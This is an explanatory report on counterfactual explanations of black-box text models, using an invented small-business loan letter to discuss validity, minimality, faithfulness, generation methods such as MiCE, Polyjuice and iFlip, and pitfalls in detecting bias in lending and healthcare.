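# Counterfactual explanations of black-box language models: whether they are faithful, whether people can use them, and their limits in lending and healthcare

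## What is a counterfactual explanation of a text model's decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's input that would have changed its decision. For a text model, the explanation has the form "if the text had said X, the decision would have been Y". Philosophers use the word "counterfactual" for statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Researchers in law and machine learning borrowed it for automated decisions. When a lender's model rejects an application, the applicant and the official who oversees the lender may both want a reason, but neither can look inside the model to find one.

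Take an invented case. A woman writes to a bank to ask for a small-business loan:

> I have worked as a mobile hairdresser for three years and would like £20,000 to open a salon. The business took £38,000 last year. I missed a payment on my van in March.

The bank runs the letter through a model, which returns "reject". Someone then tests two changes separately. The payment edit replaces the last sentence with "I have made every payment I owe on time." The occupation edit changes only "hairdresser" to "bookkeeper" and "salon" to "office". If the model returns "approve" both times, each altered letter is a counterfactual edit, and each gives an explanation that is true of this model: a letter with a clean payment record would have got the loan, and so would a letter from a bookkeeper. The bank would be happy to print the first explanation on its refusal, but would probably prefer not to print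 the second.

The bank could use either of two kinds of model to assess the letter. A text classifier is a program trained on labelled examples, here old letters marked "approve" or "reject", to sort new texts into fixed classes. It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold. A prompted language model is a general-purpose system like those behind chatbots. The bank gives it the letter with a plain-English instruction to answer "approve" or "reject", and treats the answer as the decision.

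To an outsider, a text model is a black box. Anyone with access can submit a text and see the output, but the computation in between may involve billions of numbers, which the model's owner often keeps private. Counterfactual edits require only the input and output. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out that an edit to one concept does not depend on the model under study. (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of text by computer, and a concept is a property of the text that a person can name, such as occupation or gender.) A developer choosing between models can therefore run the same pairs of texts through all of them and see which is most prone to gender bias, for example.

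### Highlighting words and changing them

Unlike counterfactual explanations, most explanation methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, as *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes. For text, the high-scoring words are usually highlighted in the passage. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) compares the two kinds of explanation using a made-up product review, from which a model predicts whether the customer will buy. The review describes the product as expensive but of high quality and very useful. Highlighting would mark those three descriptions. A counterfactual explanation would give a changed review, "expensive and not very useful", and report that the prediction becomes "no purchase".

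The difference matters most when a decision rests on several words together. Suppose the bank's model adds up risk points for words and rejects any letter with ten or more. The hairdresser's letter has 16 points: 5 for "missed", 4 each for "hairdresser" and "salon", and 3 for "van". Highlighting ranks "missed" first, but removing that word alone leaves 11 points, so the model still rejects the letter. Getting below ten requires removing two of the four words, and any two are enough. The payment edit replaces "missed" and "van", while the occupation edit replaces "hairdresser" and "salon". The new words carry no points, so both edited letters score 8.

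Language models do not add up points like this, but the same problem occurs in practice. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, encountered it in advertising. Advertisers wanted to keep their ads off objectionable web pages, and the classifiers that sorted the pages had vocabularies of tens of thousands of words or more. A list of scores for all those words would show which had the biggest impact, but not which combination had led to the classification. So Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class, where removing only some of them does not. For one page that a model had labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Adult sites often open with a notice welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" is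 in the set.

Later comparisons support this for other kinds of data. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) cites work in which changing the features with the highest importance scores did not always change the classification. But highlighting has the advantage that it would mark all four risky words in the hairdresser's letter, while someone who sees only the payment edit learns nothing about the effect of her occupation.

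### The 2017 proposal

Martens and Provost only removed words, which cannot show what a text lacked. The general version of the idea, and most of its current vocabulary, comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They name Martens and Provost's work as the closest earlier work in machine learning. They were writing during a debate over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. They thought it gave no such binding right. They also doubted that explaining a model's internal workings would help a layperson much. Even the toy network they trained for one of their demonstrations had 941 adjustable weights.

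They avoided this problem by reporting which outside facts the decision depended on, without explaining the model's internal workings. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that she would have received an offer if she earned £45,000. The general form is that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation describes the case that differs least from the actual one but leads to a different decision. This case is called the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

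Such a statement describes only the model's behavior. Wachter and colleagues compare it to saying that a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn would not have trusted a Leo. That can be true even if the belief about star signs is silly. Similarly, the occupation edit shows that the bank's model treats hairdressers worse than bookkeepers, but not whether hairdressers are worse borrowers.

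Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help the person affected by a decision in three ways. She should be able to understand why it was made, have grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. If the van company recorded the March payment wrongly, for example, the hairdresser now knows that the mistake led to the refusal and has grounds to contest it. The advice on what to change holds only while the model stays the same, or if the lender promises to honour it. The proposal was not law, but a later court ruling included something close to it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about an Austrian credit-scoring case, it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

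One explanation is often not enough. The closest change may involve something the person cannot alter, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different explanations. A single explanation can also fail to reveal a factor the model uses, as their own demonstration shows. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, on data known to produce models biased against Black students. They then looked for the changes that would make the network predict an average grade for each of five students. The two Black students needed a different exam score and a different race, while the three white students needed only a different exam score. A white student who saw only her own explanation would have had no hint that the network used race. A counterfactual that changes race is therefore evidence that the decision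 depended on race, but the lack of such a change is not evidence that race played no part.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Written as mathematics, the proposal is short. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, give the version for text. Let $x$ be the original text, $f$ the model, $y'$ the decision one would like to see and $d$ some measure of distance between texts. The counterfactual edit is the text $x'$ that solves

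$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'.$$

How to search for such a text is a separate and harder matter, because the number of possible letters has no practical limit.

The condition on the right is validity: running the model on the edited text must produce a different output. If the bank's model still rejects the letter after the payment edit, the edit is not valid, however sensible it sounds. Some research papers use these terms differently. For example, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often edits change a model's prediction and calls the result "faithfulness". In this report, that is a rate of validity, and faithfulness, in the sense used below, requires more.

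Minimality, the left-hand side, requires that the edit change no more than it needs to. An edit that gave the hairdresser both a new trade and a clean payment record would be valid, but not minimal. Which edit counts as smallest depends on the choice of $d$. Kalyvas and colleagues use two measures, one that counts changes on the surface of the text and one that compares meanings. The occupation edit is smaller when counted in words, since it swaps two words while the payment edit rewrites a sentence. For the applicant, though, keeping up with a van loan is surely a smaller step than changing trades. Validity and minimality can also conflict. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), asking language models for the smallest possible change cut their average rate of valid edits from 97% to 36% on one dataset.

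Nothing in the formula mentions people, or what goes on inside the model. That is where the other three properties come in.

Plausibility is how convincing or natural an explanation seems. For example, a loan officer will find it plausible that a missed payment sank an application, because that fits how loan officers think. A related term in work on text is fluency, which Wang and colleagues use for whether the edited text reads like something a person might have written. Plausibility needs separate attention because the formula can also produce nonsense. The same mathematics describes adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make a classifier go wrong. In images, these alterations can be nearly invisible. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must describe a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as how close that world is to the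 actual one.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what led the model to its output. In the points model above, "we refused you because you missed a payment" is only partly faithful, though the loan officer would have accepted it. The word "missed" supplied 5 of the 16 points, and the payment edit changed the decision only because it also removed the word "van", which is not evidence of whether she pays her debts.

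*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual reasoning, with whether it is plausible, meaning that it convinces people. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because one that looked odd would at least have put the judge on guard. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should never test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. People who don't know how the model works can only report how convincing they find the explanation, and people who already know wouldn't need it.

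Agarwal and colleagues argue that language models make the problem worse, because their training favours fluent, human-sounding reasons whether or not those reasons describe the computation. Gat and colleagues note that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and that a model can encode a fact, so that a researcher could recover it from the model's internal state, without using it in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be faithful in every case, so they called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and judging whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input. That is sensible, but it requires a way to measure the degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still classes this as an open problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect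 tests and the results vary between tasks and models.

An explanation is useful if it helps someone do what they wanted it for. The payment edit may be valid but of little use to the hairdresser, because she cannot change what happened in March. If the model approved a version of the letter that reported a year of prompt payments since then, that version would give her something to aim for. Neither usefulness nor faithfulness guarantees the other. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an unfaithful explanation can be useful by imagining a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

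### Who the explanation is for

The usefulness of a counterfactual explanation depends on who is using it. Martens and Provost already distinguished between developers, managers and customers. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that counterfactual explanations often fail users because researchers overlook how much users' objectives differ. Three kinds of users matter most in lending and medicine.

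One audience for these explanations is the model's auditor, who may work for the developer, the bank or a regulator. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists regulators and auditors among those who may demand explanations as proof that a system meets legal and ethical standards. An auditor cares less about one hairdresser than about whether occupation changes the decision across thousands of letters. A single edit can raise the suspicion that it does, but Wachter and colleagues themselves thought that large-scale statistics would be better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

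Professionals such as loan officers and doctors make decisions with the model's help. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), they need appropriate trust in the model, and their questions change over time; for example, a doctor wants an overview of a risk model when starting to use it, and later wants the reasons behind one patient's score. The loan officer has to judge whether the model is right about this letter, and the occupation edit could be a good reason for her to overrule it.

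The applicant wants to contest the decision or to find recourse, meaning a change she can make to get a better one. The occupation edit makes no sense as advice, since she shouldn't have to retrain as a bookkeeper to borrow money for a salon, but it may be her best ground for complaint. The payment edit gives her something to work on, but if the bank sends her only that one, she will never find out about the occupation edit.

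## How are counterfactual edits of a text produced?

A person made the two edits to the hairdresser's letter by reading it and guessing what might matter. A program has to search for such edits. It should find the text $x'$ closest to the original $x$ among all texts that would get the desired decision.

McAleese and Keane (2024) note in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* that counterfactual explanations were first widely used on tables of explicit features. In such a table, income is a number, and a program can raise it from £30,000 a little at a time until the decision changes. The words in a letter can't be adjusted this way, because there is no word halfway between "hairdresser" and "bookkeeper", and it isn't obvious whether changing "hairdresser" to "barber" would bring the decision closer to changing.

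The usual way to give texts a distance anyway is to count words. The word-level Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers often divide it by the length of the original:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions}}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

The hairdresser's letter has 33 words. The occupation edit substitutes three, counting the "a" that becomes "an" before "office", so its distance is 3/33, or about 0.09. The payment edit takes eight changes, or 0.24. But changing one word to give "I missed no payment on my van in March" reverses the sentence's meaning at a distance of only 0.03. The main alternative is to have a language model turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and to compare the lists. A paraphrase of the whole letter then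 counts as close, even if it shares few words with the original.

No method can try every candidate text, whichever measure it uses. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 50 billion ways to replace two words of this letter. Practical methods therefore try a small number of promising texts and return the best one they find.

### Methods before 2025

Some of the earliest work on producing counterfactual edits concerned finance. In *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020) collected 4,098 news items about possible company mergers and trained a classifier on 3,120 of them to predict whether a deal will be completed or remain a rumour. To explain a prediction, their program ranked the words by how much removing each one changed the classifier's score. It then hid the most important word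 and used a language model to suggest substitutes that fitted the grammar. It kept only those that also appeared on a list of words typical of the opposite class, and worked down the ranking until the prediction changed. The list for completed deals included "announced" and "agreement", and the list for rumours included "talks" and "considering".

The grammar step was meant to prevent explanations like "John not the film", which might well change the classification of "John loved the film" but which no one would write. When no substitute worked, the program deleted or inserted words instead, which gave less plausible results. The word list was a bigger restriction, because every substitute had to come from it.

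In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) replaced the list with a trained editor. The editor is a language model that fills gaps in text, trained further on texts with their most influential words hidden. Each text came with its label in front, so the editor learned which words go with which label. To explain a new prediction, MiCE hides the text's most influential words, puts the opposite label in front and uses the editor to fill the gaps. For the hairdresser, it might replace "missed" and "van" with words that suit an approved letter.

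MiCE also has to hide enough of the text to change the model's decision without making the edit needlessly large. To find the right amount, it runs a binary search over shares between 0 and 55% of the text, tries 15 refillings at each share, and carries the three most promising texts into the next round. After the first round, this requires running the explained model on 180 candidates per round.

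On film reviews, MiCE found an edit that changed the classifier's prediction for every review, and the edits changed 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, 92% of edits succeeded and they changed 33% of the words. In one glowing review that ended with the score "7/10", MiCE changed only the score, to "4/10", and the classifier labeled the review negative. Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 small edits and found that MiCE changed numerical scores much more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score instead of the rest of the review.

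MiCE has two drawbacks for someone in the hairdresser's position. It finds influential words using the model's gradients, which measure how sharply the score responds to each word, and computing them requires access to the model's internals. Its edits are also not minimal in the strict sense that Martens and Provost used, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction.

Polyjuice instead generates edits before querying the model being explained. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built it by training GPT-2, an early text generator, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. Users can choose one of eight kinds of edit, such as negation, insertion, deletion or a change of quantity, and mark where in the sentence it should go. Polyjuice turns "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids", but also into "It is great for no one", an edit that human editors tend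 to miss.

This control is useful for studying one kind of change across many texts. Wu and colleagues tested negation on a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing the "a" or "the" at the start of a phrase with "no" did so 93% of the time.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out, though, that the model being explained only filters Polyjuice's finished edits, so the generator produces changes that matter to that model only by chance. Polyjuice also learned from pairs of original and edited sentences, and Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, object that many classification tasks have no such pairs.

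### Asking a language model, then checking

Newer methods skip the special training and prompt a general-purpose language model to rewrite the text. The simplest version of FIZLE, a method from 2024, tells the model to change the label with as few edits as possible. Another version first asks the model which words are important, but the model can list words that aren't in the text. In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found that this happened in 64.5% of cases when they used a small Llama model on news articles.

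FitCF gets the important words from a separate classifier instead, a version of the older language model BERT trained on the same task. A prompted model uses these words to draft edits of a few sample texts. BERT then classifies the drafts, and FitCF discards any whose label hasn't changed. The remaining edits, paired with their original texts, go into the prompt as worked examples when the model edits a new text.

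With the small Llama model on news articles, the examples led to much smaller edits. The average distance (word changes per word of the original) fell from 0.61 with FIZLE to about 0.2 with FitCF. The flip rate (the share of edits that change the label) was already 93.5% with FIZLE and was between 94% and 96% with FitCF. With a larger Qwen model, the flip rate rose from 21.5% to as much as 77%. But the version that reached 77% had an average distance of 0.99, or about one word change for every word in the original, so it's hard to call its outputs edits.

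The same language model wrote each edit and then classified it, so a high flip rate means that the model usually gave its edited text the label the edit was meant to produce. This is close to asking a model to explain its own decisions, which a later section covers. These flip rates don't show how often such edits would change the decision of a separate model that a bank uses for loans.

Many published flip rates have a related problem. Researchers also use edited texts as training data, and for that purpose an edit has to change the correct label, as a human reader would give it. An edit used as an explanation has to change the output of the model being explained, whether or not that output is correct. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 people label edited texts and compared the results with those of 15 models acting as judges. Even the best judges' flip rates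 differed from the human ones by 23 percentage points on average. That gap is an error to remove when the edits are training data, but the only way to check an explanation is to run the explained model on the edited text, whatever label another judge gives.

### One letter through the loop

In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) introduced iFlip, in which a language model proposes an edit and the explained model classifies the edited text. If the decision hasn't changed to the wanted one, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be the explained model's confidence, a list of important words, or the language model's written criticism of its own draft. Written criticism suits a black box best because it needs only the explained model's decision.

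Such a loop might edit the hairdresser's letter as follows, using the points model from the previous section. The model rejects any letter with ten or more points, and the generator receives only the decision. The rest of the letter stays the same throughout.

| Step | Last sentence of the letter | Words changed | Hidden points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I missed a payment on my van in March. | 0 | 16 | reject |
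| Propose | I missed no payment on my van in March. | 1 | 16 | reject |
| Propose again | I have made every payment I owe on time, and my brother will guarantee the loan. | 12 | 8 | approve |
| Shrink | I have made every payment I owe on time. | 8 | 8 | approve |
| Shrink further | I have made every payment on my van on time. | 5 | 11 | reject |
| Accept | I have made every payment I owe on time. | 8 | 8 | approve |

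The first proposed edit would satisfy a loan officer, but it fails because the model scores the words "missed" and "van" and ignores "no". The second edit works but includes an unnecessary guarantee. The shrinking step removes the guarantee, then makes one more cut that causes the edit to fail, so the loop returns to the last version that worked.

The accepted edit is still not the closest one, because "I made a payment on my car in March" changes only two words and also scores 8. A generator that picks edits a loan officer would consider relevant is unlikely to replace "van" with "car", so its edits would not show that this model penalises vans.

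iFlip itself leaves out the shrinking and stops at the first edit that works. When Wang, Wang and Feldhus let it continue, later drafts often undid a successful flip. With their smallest generator and written feedback, the flip rate on news articles dropped from 73.5% to 54.8%. A loop that shrinks edits therefore has to keep its last valid version, as the one in the table does.

### How well iFlip did

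Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested iFlip on BERT classifiers, using film reviews, news articles with four possible topics, and pairs of sentences where the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They compared iFlip with the simple version of FIZLE, with CGG, which puts the most important quarter of the words into the prompt, and with Causal What-Ifs, which has a language model reflect on its own edits over several rounds.

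The table gives results for the largest of three generators, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The iFlip results use written feedback. The first number is the flip rate, and the second is how similar in meaning the edit is to the original, where 1 means no difference.

| Texts | FIZLE | CGG | Causal What-Ifs | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% / 0.868 | 88.7% / 0.869 | 92.2% / 0.788 | 99.6% / 0.895 |
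| News articles | 41.6% / 0.707 | 52.6% / 0.694 | 63.6% / 0.461 | 90.0% / 0.527 |
| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40.2% / 0.903 | 30.7% / 0.846 | 37.2% / 0.816 | 56.6% / 0.821 |
| Sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 53.4% / 0.929 | 27.1% / 0.937 | 42.0% / 0.904 | 68.0% / 0.861 |

iFlip has the highest flip rate in every row. Averaged over all generators and kinds of feedback, its rate was 79% higher than the other methods' in relative terms, at a cost of 5% in similarity. The average hides a good deal, though. On news articles the extra flips came with much larger changes than FIZLE or CGG made, and on sentence pairs iFlip still failed for about a third of the texts or more. The generators date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

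iFlip's advantage seems to come mostly from retrying. With the smallest generator, FIZLE flipped the classifier's label on 31% of the news articles and CGG on 51%. A version of iFlip that retried without feedback flipped 74%, about the same as with written feedback. Naming the words most important to the classifier raised the rate to 80% with one measure of importance and lowered it to 73% with another, while naming random words gave 79%. When the generator edited the first sentence of a pair, naming random words gave the highest flip rate of all the settings compared. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that naming the most important words led to smaller edits than naming the least important ones, but that the generators often ignored the listed words and rephrased whole sentences.

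The human ratings favoured iFlip more clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, its edits scored 5.1 for completeness, against 3.3 for FIZLE and 2.8 for CGG. The scores for overall satisfaction were 5.1, 2.9 and 2.7, and those for feasibility were 4.8, 3.4 and 2.8. Only three people rated the edits, which were of ten news articles. The guidelines also told them to judge completeness by whether the edited text supports its new label, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

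### How edits go wrong

Those guidelines include examples of unnatural insertions. In one, "The company reported lower profits this quarter" becomes "lower profits this sports quarter", and the classifier's label changes from business to sports. In another, a sentence about Apple winning an innovation award becomes "Apple Inc. won the World Cup". The guidelines recommend low marks for both, which is fair if the edits are judged as writing. But if a real classifier changed its label because of "sports quarter", its developer would want to know, because one misplaced word had outweighed the rest of the sentence. An edit that rewrote the whole article to be about football would get better marks, but the developer would learn less from it.

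Unnatural edits don't always change the classifier's label. FIZLE turned a report that IBM had built the world's fastest supercomputer into one in which IBM, "the tennis giant", had the world's fastest serve, but the classifier still labelled it science and technology.

An edit that changes several things at once is a harder problem to spot. Wang, Wang and Feldhus present one such edit as a success. The original article reports that the mining company Gold Fields won an appeal in its fight against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover, and the classifier labels it business. After two rounds, iFlip's version is about worldwide debate over mining and concern at the United Nations, and the classifier labels it world news. The takeover, the price and the rival company are all gone. The edit is valid, but readers can't tell which of these changes changed the label. Similarly, if an edit in a loan letter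 changed the applicant's trade, income and payment record together, she couldn't tell which of them mattered. Some methods therefore try to change one concept and hold the others fixed, and a later section looks at how accurately they do it.

Repeated attempts can make this worse. In one sentence pair, a ballerina stands on her toes. Over five rounds, the description grew to include a packed theatre, a sunrise in a park and finally a beach full of sunbathers, but the label never changed.

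Edits can also reflect the generator's biases more than the behaviour of the model being explained. Wu and colleagues warn that Polyjuice may produce some kinds of edit more often than others in unpredictable ways, and they found it slightly more likely to use negative words in some contexts. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 film reviews where both had changed the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the humans had changed. So a single review can have several quite different valid edits, and the one a user sees depends on who or what produced it.

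Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested iFlip more directly. They took the edits they had made for the BERT classifiers and ran them through classifiers built on RoBERTa, a related model they had not used to produce the edits. With the largest generator and written feedback, 94% of the film-review edits and 78% of the news edits changed RoBERTa's label too. The sentence-pair edits changed RoBERTa's label slightly more often than that of BERT, the model they were meant to explain.

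The generator may mostly be writing a typical text of the other class, which any competent classifier would recognise. The two classifiers may also rely on the same features, since both learned from the same kinds of labelled text. Either way, an edit that changes every model's prediction reveals little about what is peculiar to one of them. The occupation edit would be far more useful to a bank's auditor if it changed the decision at that bank and nowhere else.

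## Does an edit that flips the decision show what the model relied on?

A valid edit proves that one change, as worded, changes one output. A prompted language model may pick its words partly at random, so the tester has to run both texts several times to be sure of this. But people usually also want to infer whether the hairdresser's missed payment was the reason for the refusal, how much it counted, and whether the model treats other applicants the same way.

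### The concept or the wording

An edit that changes a fact also changes the wording, and the model may react to the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions about individual patients to the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate does not by itself show that the model treats men and women differently.

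Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every edit with paraphrases that change the same share of the text, because heavier rewording flips more answers. When they asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage their condition at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. They then repeated an earlier study of medical triage, which had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models. When they compared the edits with paraphrases, only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant. All five involved a more colourful writing style and the smaller of two models, and none involved gender.

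This doesn't prove that the models ignored gender. The triage data had only 100 cases, and paraphrasing a clinical text can slightly change its meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. But the method does detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped the smaller model's answer 87% of the time.

For the hairdresser's letter, a tester could change "mobile hairdresser" to "hairdresser who visits clients at home". If harmless rewordings like this also turn the refusal into an approval, the occupation edit is still valid, but it is little evidence of how the model treats occupations. The rewordings show that the decision on this letter is fragile, which the bank should know.

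### When no single edit works, or several do

Suppose the hairdresser has also sent no accounts, so the bank can't verify her income. Two invented rules would both reject her letter. One rejects anyone with arrears (overdue payments) or unverified income, and the other rejects only people with both.

| Version of the letter | Arrears OR unverified income | Arrears AND unverified income |
|---|---|---|
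| Original | reject | reject |
| Payments up to date | reject | approve |
| Income verified | reject | approve |
| Both changes | approve | approve |

Under the OR rule, neither change alone flips the decision. Someone who tried one edit at a time might conclude that the model used neither fact, although either fact was enough to get the application rejected. The same problem arises in law with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. When two separate causes are each sufficient, the outcome is overdetermined, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) points out that neither cause passes the test.

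Under the AND rule, either change is enough, so two different explanations are true. The bank can tell the applicant either that she would have got the loan with a clean payment record or that she would have got it with verified income. Each explanation sounds like the reason for the refusal but leaves out the other fact.

The smallest valid edit is also easy to misread. Under the OR rule, either fact alone is enough for an unfavorable decision, so the edit has to change both, which might wrongly suggest that the decision required the two facts together. The AND rule does require both facts, but the smallest edit changes only one.

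*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. A decision is made "because" of something only if it has a single sufficient reason. By this standard, the AND rule rejects the hairdresser because of her arrears and unverified income together. Under the OR rule, each of these is a sufficient reason on its own, so no "because" statement holds. The OR rule still allows an "even if" statement: the bank would have refused her even if she had made every payment, since her income is unverified. That would be more useful to her than a report that the payment edit failed. But showing that a fact guarantees refusal whatever else changes takes far more tests than finding one edit that works.

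Another approach widens the definition of a cause. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) does this for formal models of argument, in which some arguments defeat others. It uses "actual causality", a broader family of definitions that can treat a combination of facts as a cause. An explanation of this kind always exists for why an argument is accepted, even when there is no but-for explanation.

Discrimination can follow the same pattern as the OR rule. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a hypothetical job applicant who would still have been denied an interview if they were white, or if they were a man, but would have been offered one if they were a white man. A model that rejects everyone who is not both white and male would treat a woman of colour this way, and testing race and gender separately would miss it. To rule out discrimination,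 a tester also has to check combinations of features, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features that a lender may not use give 1,023 combinations, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

Huang and Grote warn that when many explanations are true, a decision-maker can pick whichever one serves its own interests. Always giving the smallest change doesn't solve this, because which change is smallest depends on the distance measure. In one of their examples, an applicant called Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, which counts as the smallest change, but would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact however distance is measured. This seems right, since the size of an edit doesn't affect whether the model used the information that the edit changed.

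### A flip does not measure size

Suppose the bank's model gives each letter a score between 0 and 1 and approves those that reach 0.50. The hairdresser's letter scores 0.42. The payment edit raises the score to 0.71, the occupation edit to 0.55, and replacing "van" with "car" to 0.52. All three edits flip the decision, but they raise the score by 0.29, 0.13 and 0.10. Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell that the payment record matters almost three times as much as the word "van".

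Whether an edit flips the decision depends on how much it changes the letter's score and how far that score was from the threshold. An increase of 0.10 is enough to flip the decision for a letter that scores 0.42 but not for one that scores 0.30. A letter could rise from 0.10 to 0.48, a bigger change than any of the hairdresser's, and the bank would still reject it. So a flip rate over many letters partly measures how many of them were borderline before the edit.

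Yang and colleagues found a gender bias that rarely changed the model's answer. They asked a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities) by about 0.5. That would cut a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%. But the log-odds varied by around 15 to 20 from one biography to the next, so few biographies were close to 50%. The gender swap therefore flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. In lending, a bias of this kind would harm mainly borderline applicants, and an auditor whose sample contained few of them could overlook it.

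Measuring such effects requires scores or probabilities, which the owners of some language models don't release. If a bank's model returns only "approve" or "reject", an outsider can observe little except whether an edit flips the decision.

### Edits that change more than one thing

The occupation edit replaces only three words, but they suggest several things about the applicant. A bookkeeper probably has steadier work than a hairdresser, and an office costs less to fit out than a salon. Changing "hairdresser" to "electrician" would also change the applicant's likely gender, which she never mentions. If the decision flips, the tester can't tell whether the model responded to the trade, the income it implies or the gender. Adding the applicant's profit and gender to both versions would help, but both would then differ from the letter she wrote.

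In real texts, most properties tend to occur with others in this way. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate two effects that a property can have. The natural effect includes the influence of whatever usually occurs with the property. The isolated effect is that of the property alone, measured when texts with and without it have the same mix of everything else. They were studying how texts affect human readers, but the distinction applies equally to a model.

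Isolating the effect of one property of a text is difficult because nobody can list everything else in the text. Any summary of the rest leaves something out, and if the model reacts to what is missing, the estimate is biased. But Lin and colleagues show that adding detail to the summary makes it harder to find texts that differ in that property and are otherwise alike.

Whether to measure the natural or the isolated effect depends on the question. *Text-Transport* (2023) uses natural effects because optimism, for instance, nearly always comes with positive emotion, and the effect of optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret. An auditor who wants to know how hairdressers fare at this bank should include everything that goes with the trade. The auditor needs the isolated effect only to accuse the bank of penalising the trade itself.

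### What to hold fixed

To decide which other properties to hold fixed, a tester should consider why they vary with the concept. Suppose that people with more schooling are more likely to become bookkeepers and also write more polished letters, and that the model rates polished letters more highly. Comparing existing letters from bookkeepers and hairdressers would then make occupation look more important than it is. Schooling is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the concept (occupation) and, by another route (writing style), the model's output. Changing the occupation in a letter without changing its style avoids this problem.

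A mediator lies on the path from the concept to the output. The hairdresser's trade affects her business's annual revenue, which the model may use. If an edit changes her trade but keeps the revenue at £38,000, it measures the direct effect of occupation. If it also changes the revenue to what she would probably have earned as a bookkeeper, it measures the total effect. Both are legitimate, but they can differ greatly, so an explanation should make clear which one it reports.

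Comparing only some of the letters can also mislead an auditor. For example, both the applicant's trade and the bank's decision may affect who complains, so looking only at letters from applicants who later complained would distort the apparent link between trade and decision. Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider.

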